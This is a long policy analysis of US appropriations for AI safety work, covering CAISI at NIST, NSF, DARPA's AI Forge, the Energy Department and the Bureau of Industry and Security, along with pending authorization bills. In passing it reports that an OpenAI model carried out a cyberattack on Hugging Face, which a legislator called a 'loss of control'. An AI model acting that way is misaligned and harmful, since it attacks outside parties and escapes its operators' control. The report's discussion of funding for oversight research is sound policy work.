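About $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign AI systems, including testing them for vulnerabilities and national security threats. Another $5 million would go to research and published evaluations of leading models, aimed at "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". Most of the $11 million would probably count as AI safety spending. The $5 million is harder to classify, since testing a model for political bias has little to do with whether people can control it.

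Within NIST's research account, AI work would gain $17 million, while quantum research would lose $28 million and biotechnology $19 million. The cuts total $47 million, so about $30 million would be left over even if they covered the whole AI increase.

Neither chamber's NIST total shows whether appropriators accepted the increase for CAISI. The House committee's CJS bill, *H.R. 8845* (2026), would put $1 billion into NIST's research account. Of this, $274.6 million is for earmarks, which leaves $725.4 million for NIST's own research, slightly less than the administration requested. Under the bill, the rest of NIST's research would get about 16% less than in FY2026 if CAISI got its $27 million, or about 14% less if CAISI stayed at $11 million.

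The bill's paragraphs on NIST set no sum for CAISI, although appropriators do write sums of this size into law. The same bill reserves "not less than $16,400,000" for enforcing duties on unfairly priced or subsidised Chinese imports, and sets aside $37 million for Manufacturing USA, a network of manufacturing institutes supported by NIST.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft would give NIST $1.1 billion in total, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The summary lists AI among the fields this would support but gives no figure for CAISI. It's also unclear whether the total includes earmarks, which matters because NIST's FY2026 total was $1.85 billion with earmarks and $1.18 billion without them.

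Any sum for CAISI would most likely be in the documents that accompany the two bills. The House document is House Report 119-652, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, dated 15 May 2026. The Senate document is the Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

The Senate committee had more money to divide than the House committee. Its bill totals $81.06 billion, about $3 billion more than the FY2026 act and $3.7 billion above the House ceiling. But other programs in the bill also needed the extra money. For example, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) put $1.62 billion into the account that pays for the 2030 census, $421 million more than the House committee did.

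### How much the senators caused

The four senators asked for $10 million for a list of purposes, and two months later Congress agreed to up to $10 million for much the same list. Based on timing alone, their request looks decisive, but the case looks weaker when we consider what might have happened without it.

The Biden administration already wanted the institute. The Commerce Department had created it, and NIST had apparently worked out how to spend $10 million. If NIST also suggested that sum directly to the appropriators, the match between the letter and the final bill is weak evidence that the letter had any effect.

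Schumer also backed the funding, and a majority leader can settle disputes that appropriators can't. "I fought for this funding," he said when he announced it. He didn't mention the four senators' letter, and they didn't mention him in their statement. Schumer and the senators all had reason to claim credit, so neither account is good evidence of who persuaded the negotiators.

The $10 million was also cheap to agree to. It came from within NIST's research account and was only about 1.2% of NIST's own research money. By agreeing, appropriators could satisfy the White House, the majority leader and several colleagues at once.

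The direction may have raised NIST's spending on the institute by less than $10 million. NIST had started the institute without one and could lawfully have kept paying for it from the same account. Because the White House supported the institute, NIST would probably have spent at least part of the money on it anyway.

The letter still probably helped. Republicans controlled the House at the time and could easily have come to want the institute removed, since it grew out of Biden's AI policy. Support from Young and Rounds made it harder to treat the money as a Democratic project. Cantwell chaired the committee responsible for NIST, so her signature also showed appropriators that she wouldn't object to their funding an institute that no law had specifically authorized.

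The senators therefore deserve some credit for the $10 million and almost none for the institute's existence. Congress would more likely than not have provided something similar without their letter, though perhaps with less money or vaguer terms. The best evidence of the letter's effect would be the negotiators' working drafts from before 5 January, but negotiators don't normally publish such drafts. If those drafts already had $10 million for the institute, the letter did very little.

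FY2026 is in some ways a better example of Congress acting on its own than 2024, when appropriators funded something the president at the time had started. Under Republican majorities in both chambers, appropriators renewed the money for 2026 even though the president had asked for a much smaller NIST. But the administration had chosen to keep the office, so Congress wasn't overruling it on CAISI. It's also unclear which members asked for the renewal.

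A legislator could reasonably try this again for another small office that the administration already supports, particularly if the agency can absorb the cost. But the case is poor evidence that four senators could fund an office the White House opposed, or secure $100 million for one it supported.

### Why the figure stayed at $10 million

The table compares CAISI's funding with what NIST had for its own research, without earmarks, in millions of dollars.

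| | CAISI | NIST's own research |
|---|---|---|
| FY2024 | up to 10 | 857.2 |
| FY2025 | 10 | 857.2 |
| FY2026 | up to 10 | 843.9 |
| FY2027 request | 27 or 28 | 729.2 |

In FY2025, the stopgap continued the previous year's funding, so appropriators had no occasion to set a new figure for the institute. In FY2026 they could set one, but NIST's research budget was shrinking, so each extra dollar for CAISI would have deepened the cuts to other NIST research. NIST's supporters had also spent the year fighting off a much larger cut, so keeping CAISI at $10 million probably looked like a success.

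The administration didn't push for more that year either. By July 2026 it had changed its position. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told the House Science Committee that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. He said it was hard to recruit expert testers who could easily earn more at private companies. Level funding makes this worse, because $10 million pays for fewer people each year as salaries rise.

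Congress also hasn't passed a law establishing CAISI. A bill to do so cleared the Senate Commerce Committee by voice vote in 2024 but didn't become law. Senators Cantwell and Young introduced a new version with two colleagues in February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. In June the House Science Committee approved a separate bill, H.R. 9363, that would authorize $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) and FedScoop. The bill's sponsor thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. Appropriators can provide more without such a law, but until one passes, their most obvious starting point is the previous year's $10 million.

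The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, has done much better. The House draft for FY2027 would raise its funding from $235 million to $450 million, and the Senate draft would raise it to $414.2 million. Either increase would be more than 17 times CAISI's FY2026 budget. The bureau has its own account, so members can see its funding in the bill and debate it. It also has an established enforcement job that appeals to members worried about China. CAISI's new duty to evaluate Chinese models may attract some of the same support.

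Another stopgap would delay any increase. If one ran until 31 March 2027 at last year's rate, CAISI would have received about $5 million by then, half its usual annual funding. If Congress then approved the full request, NIST would have six months left in the fiscal year to start filling the 34 new posts. It wouldn't have to spend all the money in that time, because the House bill would set no deadline for spending NIST's research money.

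## Other agencies that could fund AI safety

A member of Congress who can't get CAISI more than $10 million could seek AI safety funding through other agencies. The main alternatives are the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Defense and Energy Departments, and the Bureau of Industry and Security. NSF and the bureau share a spending ceiling with CAISI, but AI safety money in the defense or energy bill would take nothing from NIST.

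### The National Science Foundation

For FY2027 the administration wants to cut NSF's main account, Research and Related Activities, from $7.18 billion to $3.41 billion. The House committee proposed $6.44 billion, according to *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026) by COSSA, an association that represents social scientists. That is a 10% cut, but the bill would also make the account pay for NSF's education programmes, which had a separate $938 million in FY2026. Counting that money, the cut is about 21%. The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $8.8 billion for NSF as a whole, slightly more than in FY2026.

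NSF has already run an AI safety programme. Its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals for $20 million in grants over FY2023 and FY2024, with up to $800,000 for smaller projects and up to $1.5 million for larger ones. NSF partnered with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, so private money probably covered about a quarter of the funding.

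The programme's rules excluded proposals that would make a system safer mainly by making it more accurate at standard tasks. That exclusion would be useful in a new programme, because almost any AI project can claim that better performance makes a system safer. But the rules also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which covers much of what people now mean by AI safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into helping with a weapon.

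In one round of awards, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. Harvard researchers sought mathematical assurances that generative AI systems such as ChatGPT won't stray from intended behaviour, and a team from UCLA and Illinois worked on checking the safety of AI systems that generate sequences. Most of the other projects dealt with robots, self-driving cars, power grids or general methods for systems that learn by trial and error. Princeton researchers, for example, planned a monitor that would step in when a robot was about to do something dangerous. Only a small part of this safety research would help CAISI test an advanced model.

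The last deadline for proposals was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the programme. Even at its peak, the programme was small. Rutgers (2025) reported that NSF requested $729 million for AI in FY2025, 10% above its FY2023 level. The programme's $10 million a year was therefore about 1.5% of NSF's AI spending when the programme began.

The House subcommittee's FY2024 draft included up to $20 million for similar NSF research on AI explainability, or why a system produces a particular output, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Gil on the Hill February 2026* (2026). The final act, according to Rutgers, set no amount for AI at NSF and only encouraged work on transparency, interpretability and explainability.

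By contrast, the House committee's report for FY2027 *directs* NSF to prioritise research serving national security, including work "to advance AI and quantum computing", but only *encourages* it to support research on AI's effects on society.

A member of Congress who wanted to revive the safety programme could request a proviso like this invented example in NSF's research account: "Provided, That not less than $20,000,000 shall be for competitively awarded research on the interpretability, control and security of advanced AI systems, and not for research that primarily improves their performance." The $20 million minimum is less than 0.3% of the account's FY2026 funding. The last clause uses the old programme's test, and the word "security" makes the research on adversaries eligible again.

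### AI Forge

The closest successor is AI Forge, which NSF developed with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. CAISI works with both agencies. According to DARPA's first report on the research challenges (DARPA, 2026), the idea came from the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for a DARPA-led programme on three subjects. *Interpretability* research tries to make an AI system's behaviour and decisions understandable to people. *Control* research looks for ways to keep a system within set limits and prove that it has stayed there. *Adversarial robustness* is the ability to keep working properly under deliberate attack.

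All three count as AI safety under the definition used here. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, on the programme's website, adds a fourth subject, assurance, which includes checking scientific results that human experts can't easily verify. One of its control challenges concerns AI systems that carry out research and experiments on their own. (The same page gives CAISI a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

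AI Forge projects can cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more and last up to a year, according to DARPA's request for information. The old NSF programme funded researchers for up to three or four years. AI Forge offers more money per year but less time to pursue an idea that doesn't work at first. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request, which suggests that universities want the money.

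DARPA's *AI Forge* and NSF's *AI Forge* describe the AI Forge programme but don't give its total budget or either agency's share. In late August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. The programme had therefore attracted plenty of interest, but there wasn't yet evidence that it could fund research.

It also differs from NSF's usual grants in that a forum of companies, universities and government agencies, run by a non-profit, will identify, fund and manage the projects. Eight leading AI companies attended the January 2026 workshop that helped set the research challenges. They know how their own models fail, which academics often don't. But DARPA also promotes the programme to them as a way to use university talent and prepare their products for national security work, and its stated hypothesis is that this research will speed up the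 adoption of AI. Some projects could therefore end up closer to product development than to safety.

Congress could give AI Forge dedicated funding in either the CJS bill or the defence bill. Because the administration proposed the programme, this would probably meet less resistance than funding a new programme it hadn't asked for.

### Shared computing

The FY2026 CJS act also provided $30 million for the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and students shared access to computing power, datasets and technical support. MacKenzie called the money a new appropriation in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*. The amount is three times CAISI's budget, but counting it as AI safety funding could be misleading.

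Funding shared computing is not the same as funding AI safety, because the same computer can serve different purposes. One professor might use it to study how a model hides a mistake, while another uses it to train a better image generator. MacKenzie's organisation, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill partly for "expanding the pool of researchers able to drive AI innovation". That is a fair description of what shared computing does, but it is a different goal from AI safety.

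Safety researchers need the computers because studying a large model's internals requires running it many times, and few university departments can afford that. Congress could reserve a share of the resource for interpretability, control and testing. A 20% share would be worth about $6 million at the FY2026 level. Without such a reservation, only the projects that do safety research should count as safety spending.

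NSF also announced $100 million for AI research institutes in fields such as materials discovery and education, and $75 million for open AI models for science, to which Nvidia added $77 million. These investments may be worthwhile, but most of the money will go toward building or using AI rather than making it safer.

### The Defense Department

The Senate's FY2027 draft defence bill totals nearly $1.1 trillion, including $203 billion for research, development, testing and evaluation, according to MeriTalk. The research money alone is two and a half times the Senate's entire CJS bill. An additional $100 million for AI safety would equal about 0.05% of the defence research money, compared with 12% of NIST's budget for its own research.

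The Defense Appropriations Subcommittee writes the defense appropriations bill, and most of the bill's research money is in Title IV, according to AIP's *FY2027 Department of Defense* (2026). DARPA is funded through the Research, Development, Test and Evaluation, Defense-Wide account. This account works differently from NIST's because the Pentagon divides its research request into numbered lines called *program elements*, which it lists each year in a document called the R-1. The latest edition is *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), published by the Department of War, the administration's current name for the Department of Defense.

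DARPA's Defense Research Sciences line, number 0601101E, falls under "budget activity 1", or basic research (HigherGov, *Defense Research Sciences*). Other budget activities cover applied research, prototypes and improvements to equipment already in service. Appropriators set a figure for each line in the tables that accompany their bill, and the Pentagon generally needs the committees' approval to move large sums between lines. NIST has more freedom to divide its lump sum.

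A member therefore wouldn't usually need a proviso and could instead ask for an increase to one line, with a short (invented) entry in the table such as "Program increase: AI control and interpretability research, $20,000,000". The entry would have to name a subject rather than a university, because the House accepts no earmarks in the defence bill. The choice of line would also matter, because money in a basic research line would suit a university studying why models deceive their users, while a prototype line would favour contractors with something to deliver.

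Most of the Pentagon's planned AI spending has nothing to do with safety. For FY2027 it requested $46 billion through budget reconciliation for government-owned AI infrastructure, which is 4,600 times CAISI's budget and about five times NSF's. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion plan for secure data centres and supercomputers, and Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports a procurement line for the same purpose. These sums probably overlap with the $46 billion, so they shouldn't be added to it.

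The reconciliation request will probably fail because the Republican majorities have little time left to pass it. House appropriators called the approach "risky and uncoordinated", and the Senate draft moves nearly $69 billion of the requested money into the regular bill. MeriTalk names missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions among the priorities there, but not AI data centres.

Setting aside even 0.1% of the Pentagon's $46 billion infrastructure request to test the models that run on that infrastructure would provide $46 million, more than four times what CAISI gets now. Supporters could argue that the Pentagon needs its own computers to test models on secret data, and some of the hardware might be used for that.

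### The Energy Department

The Energy and Water Development Subcommittee funds the Energy Department, whose Office of Science pays for much of the research at the national laboratories. The laboratories have some of the world's largest supercomputers, and staff at those that design nuclear weapons have classified knowledge that no university or AI company is allowed to have. The department's nuclear security agency has worked with Anthropic to test whether the company's models reveal dangerous nuclear information. CAISI would struggle to write such a test without help from people who have that classified knowledge.

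There is less evidence of funding for AI safety. In its FY2024 bill, the Senate committee recommended $135 million for AI research across the Department of Energy's Office of Science, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Related items in that year's House and Senate drafts were mainly for applying AI to areas such as climate modelling and battery design. The item closest to safety was a House proposal to spend $5 million on university research into making computer-controlled energy systems more resilient.

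The department's main AI effort since then has been the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that agencies including NSF and NASA would provide the money, which will pay for research awards, datasets and facilities. None of this is AI safety spending, and NSF's safety research could face more competition for grants because the agency has to contribute.

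The programme also involves NIST, CAISI's parent agency, which signed an agreement with the Office of Science in August 2026 to support the mission. One NIST project will use AI to try to increase drone production tenfold in two years, and another will develop AI agents that detect and repair cyberattacks. The second could make the country's infrastructure safer, but it uses AI rather than checking whether AI is safe.

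A member of Congress could ask the subcommittee to include a sentence like this invented one for the Energy Department in its report: "Within the funds provided, the Committee directs the Department to spend not less than $10,000,000 on evaluating advanced AI models for nuclear, chemical and biological risks, in coordination with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation." Without the coordination requirement, the department's laboratories and CAISI could each build a test for the same danger.

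### The Bureau of Industry and Security

The bureau is the only one of these agencies that both chambers want to expand quickly. The House Appropriations Committee would give the bureau's account, Operations and Administration, the full $215 million increase the administration requested for FY2027, and the Senate committee would give it most of that.

Nearly $152 million of the request would pay for 290 export enforcement agents and 23 support specialists, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). That is about $485,000 a post, so CAISI's entire budget would cover 21 posts. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told appropriators that the agents would pay for themselves through fines. The law firm Sheppard Mullin concluded in *More Guards, No Guides* that the increase would go almost entirely to enforcement, with little for the staff who process export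 licences.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged appropriators to accept the increase, and people worried about AI safety can have good reasons to agree. Keeping advanced chips from a rival could give American developers more time to test their models, though it could also make them hurry to use their lead. Little of the $215 million would count as AI safety spending.

Kessler (2026), who heads the bureau, described its mission in *FY27 BIS Budget* as protecting critical technology and supply chains. The part of that mission closest to AI safety is stopping the theft of model weights. The bureau can set conditions when it licenses chips for a foreign data centre, but it needs people who can check whether the centre's security is good enough. A proviso could reserve money for them (this wording is also invented): "not less than $10,000,000 shall be for assessing the protection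 of advanced AI models at foreign facilities that receive licensed semiconductors."

Report language could also change the work of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) without specifying an amount of money. In July 2025, at the markup where Van Hollen offered his FBI amendment, the Senate committee approved another amendment urging BIS to reward people who report illegal exports of AI chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025). A member could offer a similar amendment urging rewards for people who report stolen model weights.

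### Comparing the agencies

The table gives a rough judgment of how suitable each agency is for AI safety funding. "Drift" means the risk that the money ends up making AI more capable or more widely used.

| | Room for growth | Competence | Openness of results | Risk of drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Small without a larger NIST budget | Testing advanced models | Mixed | Moderate |
| NSF | Small; the House wants a deep cut | Choosing long-term research | High | Moderate |
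| DARPA | Large | Managing short, risky projects | Mixed | High |
| Energy Department | Uncertain | Weapons knowledge, computing | Low for weapons tests | High |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Large | Investigating illegal exports | Low | Low, but most money isn't for safety |

An agency's room to grow depends mostly on the administration's priorities. The White House (2026) proposed cutting non-defence spending by $73 billion, or 10%, while asking for much more for the military. Congress rejected similar cuts for FY2026, so NSF may fare better than the White House proposed. But NSF would still have to find $20 million within a budget that is flat at best, and researchers who lost grants as a result might object.

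NSF's strongest advantage is that its grantees normally publish their work, so any company can use a better method for detecting deception and any critic can find its flaws. DARPA projects can be open too, but the agency's purpose is national security, and some results will stay secret. Secrecy is sometimes preferable, though. A published test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon might help someone design one, so it's better for the Energy Department to keep such a test secret.

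NSF's other advantage, independent expert review, is less secure than it was. Kovac reported on a proposed rule that would let political appointees rather than peer reviewers decide which research gets federal money. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said awards would still be based on merit. If the rule takes effect, a member of Congress relying on NSF to keep weak or off-topic projects out of a safety programme would have to write more of the criteria into the law.

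The risk of drift seems highest at DARPA and the Energy Department because their main customers want AI that works better. An AI system that obeys its operators more reliably is also a more useful weapon. A safety programme there could do good research and still lose its funding the following year to a project such as a faster drone. Precise wording helps, but someone in Congress also has to keep checking what the money achieved.

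### Whether to spread the money

The argument for concentrating money at CAISI is that few people can test advanced models. If Congress divided $20 million equally among CAISI and the four agencies above, each would get $4 million, which would pay for a small team but probably not for good testers, computers and secure offices together. Each team would need its own access to unreleased models, and all five would compete to hire the same experts. Congress would also find it harder to tell who was responsible if a dangerous model passed its tests.

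Spreading the money across several agencies reduces the risk of losing it all at once. NSF's safety programme closed to new proposals after two rounds, and a future administration could give CAISI a different job or close it. Money in three appropriations bills would also have supporters on three subcommittees, and an increase in defence funding wouldn't have to be offset by a cut to NIST's budget. Different agencies might try different methods, which is valuable while nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than today's.

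Testing depends on scarce staff and access to companies' models, so it makes sense to give most of the testing money to CAISI and have the Energy Department supply the nuclear knowledge. Research benefits more from variety, so NSF and DARPA could each fund several groups, and little would be lost if two of them pursued the same idea. A member of Congress with only one request should probably still choose CAISI, because an extra $10 million would double its budget but barely change the Pentagon's.

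## What a dedicated AI safety allocation would require

An extra $10 million would give CAISI a fifth of the $100 million a year that Representative Jay Obernolte thinks it needs. Congress could provide the full amount by raising one figure in the CJS bill and adding a few sentences. That would first require deciding what the money may buy, whose funding to cut by $90 million to pay for it, how long NIST has to spend it, and how CAISI hires people. Supporters would also have to decide whether to wait for a law establishing the office.

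### Where the $100 million figure comes from

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9363, would authorize $20 million a year for CAISI. Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 18 June 2026 with four colleagues, including Brian Babin, chairman of the House Science Committee, which approved it that month.

At the markup a week later, Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He argued CAISI would have too many duties for the lower sum. But he conceded that nobody could yet say exactly how much it needed, and he withdrew the amendment, Roll Call reported. Babin supported a higher figure but worried that changing it then could hurt the bill's chances later. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's top Democrat, said she would have voted for the $100 million.

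Obernolte raised the subject again at a July hearing with Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. OpenAI had disclosed that week that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. Obernolte said the attack made CAISI's work more urgent. Kratsios agreed that CAISI could use more money and said it had to be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop. He didn't endorse $100 million, and the administration had requested only $27 million or $28 million for FY2027.

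The $100 million is therefore an informed guess by the bill's sponsor, who justified it by the number of CAISI's duties, not by a count of staff or computers.

The higher figure has since appeared in a larger bill. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, includes a section on CAISI. Obernolte's summer bill, apparently a version of that draft, would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Russian business daily Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). In late November, House Republicans still hoped to pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January. But the Obernolte–Trahan draft would also override many state AI laws, so CAISI's funding would depend on a much larger dispute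 that has little to do with testing.

### H.R. 9363 and S. 3952

The main Senate bill is S. 3952, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, from Senators Young, Cantwell, Blackburn and Hickenlooper. The table compares it with the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text prepared for the House markup.

| | H.R. 9363 | S. 3952 |
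|---|---|---|
| Money for CAISI | $20 million a year, FY2027 to FY2032 | No sum in the section that establishes it |
| Main job | Measure and reduce the security risks of AI systems | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices |
| Testing companies' models | By voluntary agreement, with classified tests if needed | Voluntary, through a joint programme with the Energy Department |
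| Power to regulate | None | No new enforcement power |
| End date | Five years after enactment | None for CAISI; seven years for the joint programme |

H.R. 9363 is the more useful of the two for AI safety because it makes testing for dangerous capabilities a central duty and authorizes a specific amount, $20 million. But that is less than the administration has already requested, and House rules treat an authorized amount as a ceiling for appropriators. If the bill became law unchanged, a $100 million appropriation would exceed that ceiling and give opponents an objection they don't have now.

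The House text also has two inconsistencies to fix. It authorizes money through September 2032, but if it became law this December, the centre would close in December 2031. It also renames CAISI the "Center for AI Security and Innovation" in one place but keeps the old name in another.

Neither bill seems close to passing. FYI's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a page from the American Institute of Physics' news service, lists the committee's approval on 25 June as the latest action on H.R. 9363. According to Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation, S. 3952 was still in committee at the end of August, and the only recent step there was a corrected reprint. Both bills expire when this Congress ends.

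The bills' sponsors could reintroduce them in January under friendlier committee leaders. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lofgren would be in line to chair the House Science Committee, and Cantwell could again chair Senate Commerce. Under Lofgren, a new version of H.R. 9363 might well start at $100 million, though Democrats would still be four votes short of the 60 they would probably need in the Senate.

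### Money without an authorization

Congress doesn't have to wait for either bill. It has funded CAISI since FY2024 without a law establishing it and could legally give it $100 million the same way, though a procedural rule is an obstacle.

House Rule XXI bars regular appropriations bills from funding anything that an earlier law has not authorized, except work already in progress. The rule takes effect only if a member objects on the floor. If the presiding officer upholds the objection, the item is removed and the House continues with the rest of the bill.

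The majority can prevent this in advance. Before the House debates a spending bill, the Rules Committee writes a resolution setting the terms of debate, and that resolution can waive such objections to the bill's text. Once a simple majority adopts the resolution, nobody can use the rule against the provisions covered by the waiver. The waiver doesn't automatically cover amendments that members offer later, so CAISI's money would be safer in the Appropriations Committee's bill than in a floor amendment.

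CAISI's supporters could also argue that the money is already authorized. Section 22A of NIST's basic law assigns the agency work on AI standards, and both bills would build on it. An opponent could reply that this general authority doesn't cover an office ten times CAISI's present size. A waiver would let supporters avoid this dispute.

Senate Rule XVI allows a similar objection, but not to money that the Appropriations Committee itself recommends. The committee does have to identify the items that no law authorizes. *Senate Report 119-44*, on the FY2026 CJS bill, devotes about three pages to this requirement.

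An authorization is still worth having because it would give CAISI duties that a later administration couldn't drop just by rewriting its mission, but it can't replace the appropriation. H.R. 8516, for example, would require NIST to set up the centre only "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the text on the legislation site Bill Sponsor. If Congress passed that bill and provided no money, NIST wouldn't have to do anything.

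### Defining the work

A large appropriation that doesn't define AI safety could pay for a lot of other work. S. 3952 gives CAISI 17 functions, which include examining safeguards against AI-assisted weapons, but also listing occupations that need AI training and studying how the government could use AI against fraud. H.R. 9363 is narrower, though it still lets CAISI support American "leadership" in developing AI, which could cover almost any activity.

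H.R. 9363 covers the theft of models, attempts to trick them, and threats from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It doesn't mention keeping AI systems under human control, even though Obernolte described the Hugging Face attack as a "loss of control". CAISI could probably study human control under the bill's broader wording, but a director with other priorities could choose not to.

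Requests to appropriators can also blur this distinction. In April 2026, House members asked the leaders of the Appropriations Committee and its CJS subcommittee for "full resourcing" of NIST's AI initiatives. Their letter, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), listed support for AI innovation alongside interpretability and testing. Such a broad list may help attract signatures, but it would give NIST little guidance on how to divide $100 million.

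NIST may also have many new AI tasks to pay for. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* lists six other bills that the committee approved on the same day. Each would give NIST more work, on subjects from labelling AI-generated content to measuring the water that data centres use. NIST could be tempted to assign some of these tasks to CAISI, which would have the most money for AI.

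A workable definition of AI safety would cover testing for dangerous capabilities, research on reliability and control, and model security. Like the National Science Foundation's old safety programme, it would exclude research that mainly improves performance. CAISI would then need other money for general comparisons of Chinese and American models.

### What $100 million would buy

The table gives illustrative budgets, in millions of dollars, for the sum in H.R. 9363 and for Obernolte's figure. The unit costs are assumptions, not official estimates.

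| | $20 million | $100 million | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 9 | 45 | $300,000 a person, with benefits |
| Computing | 5 | 25 | Mostly rented AI chips at $3 an hour |
| Outside contracts | 4 | 20 | $2 million each |
| Secure offices and clearances | 1.2 | 6 | 6% of the total |
| Administration and reserve | 0.8 | 4 | 4% of the total |

On these assumptions, $20 million pays for 30 staff and two contracts, and $100 million pays for 150 staff and ten contracts. A contract could pay a biology laboratory to check whether a model's advice on growing a virus works, which CAISI couldn't do with software alone.

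The larger computing budget would cover renting 800 chips all year for $21 million, leaving $4 million for data storage and fees for using companies' models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 envisions companies giving the government access to new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Running all 800 chips for 30 days would cost about $1.7 million, and CAISI could test about 12 models a year this way, one at a time. If three companies released models in the same month, CAISI would have to rent more chips or test each model less thoroughly.

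Companies could instead let CAISI use their computers for tests, which would save much of the $25 million. But CAISI would then depend on the company it was testing for the equipment and some of the records. The national laboratories' supercomputers might not be free, since S. 3952 would make NIST reimburse the Energy Department for them unless the Commerce Secretary waived that requirement. The bill would also require the two agencies to work out how much computing such tests need, which suggests that the government has no settled estimate.

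Pay is the other big uncertainty. If the average cost of an employee were $400,000, the same 150 people would cost $60 million, and the extra $15 million would use up more than half the computing budget. The administration's FY2027 request points to a larger staff and less computing. It asked for about $16 million more for CAISI and 34 new posts for NIST's AI work, or roughly $470,000 a post including other costs. At that rate an extra $90 million would pay for about 190 new posts. (The comparison is loose, because some of the 34 may not work at CAISI.)

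The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's equivalent of CAISI, had about £66 million a year in 2025, or roughly $88 million at $1.33 to the pound, though its 2026–27 budget may be different. The 2025 figure is almost nine times CAISI's $10 million. The British institute's money probably also buys more, because it can use publicly funded supercomputers and British public-sector salaries are generally lower. With Obernolte's $100 million, CAISI would be about the size of its British counterpart or a little smaller. His figure isn't extravagant by that comparison, but a similar budget abroad doesn't prove that the money would be well spent in the US.

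### Finding the other $90 million

Raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to $100 million would require another $90 million. An offset spread across the whole $78.011 billion FY2026 CJS bill would cut it by about 0.12%. If the offset came entirely from the $844 million that NIST had for its own research, it would cut that funding by about 11%.

Taking the full $90 million from NIST's other research would not require changing the account's total. At the FY2026 level, funding for everything except CAISI would fall from $834 million to $744 million. If an average NIST researcher costs $300,000 a year, that cut is equivalent to 300 research jobs.

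The damage would be worse under the House's FY2027 draft, which already cuts NIST's research. If CAISI received $100 million, NIST's other research would have about $625 million, a quarter less than in FY2026. Quantum and biotechnology research would probably be cut, because the administration already wants to cut them. Cybersecurity work could also suffer, which would hurt CAISI itself, because it relies on other NIST laboratories to turn its findings into standards.

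The account also contains the House's earmarks, and cutting a third of them would cover the $90 million. But the cuts would hurt the members whose votes the bill needs.

The alternative is to take a small share of other agencies' budget increases. In the House draft, five of the largest increases outside NIST total $1.523 billion, according to figures from the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Taking 5.9% of each increase would raise the $90 million. The table shows the result in millions of dollars, rounded.

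| | Planned increase | Share for CAISI | Increase left |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI salaries and expenses | 746 | 44.1 | 701.9 |
| Drug Enforcement Administration | 250 | 14.8 | 235.2 |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | 215 | 12.7 | 202.3 |
| Interagency law enforcement | 184 | 10.9 | 173.1 |
| US attorneys | 128 | 7.6 | 120.4 |

No account on this list would get less than in FY2026, though inflation would offset part of the increases. The agencies would hire fewer people than planned. At the $485,000 per position in its request, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security would hire about 26 fewer people out of 313. Most of these accounts pay salaries, which agencies spend quickly, so the cuts would probably cover the first-year outlays as well.

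Spreading the cost across agencies seems better on the merits, because it would do little harm to any one of them and none to the laboratories CAISI works with. It is harder politically because a member would have to ask the subcommittee to take money from the FBI and drug enforcement. Cutting within NIST requires fewer people to agree, so it may be what the subcommittee offers.

The choice would be easier if the final bill had a higher total. The Senate's draft totals $3.7 billion more than the House's, so a final bill halfway between them would provide about $1.9 billion more than the House draft. CAISI's $90 million would be about 5% of that increase, though the census and other programmes would compete for the same money.

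### Hiring people and spending the money in time

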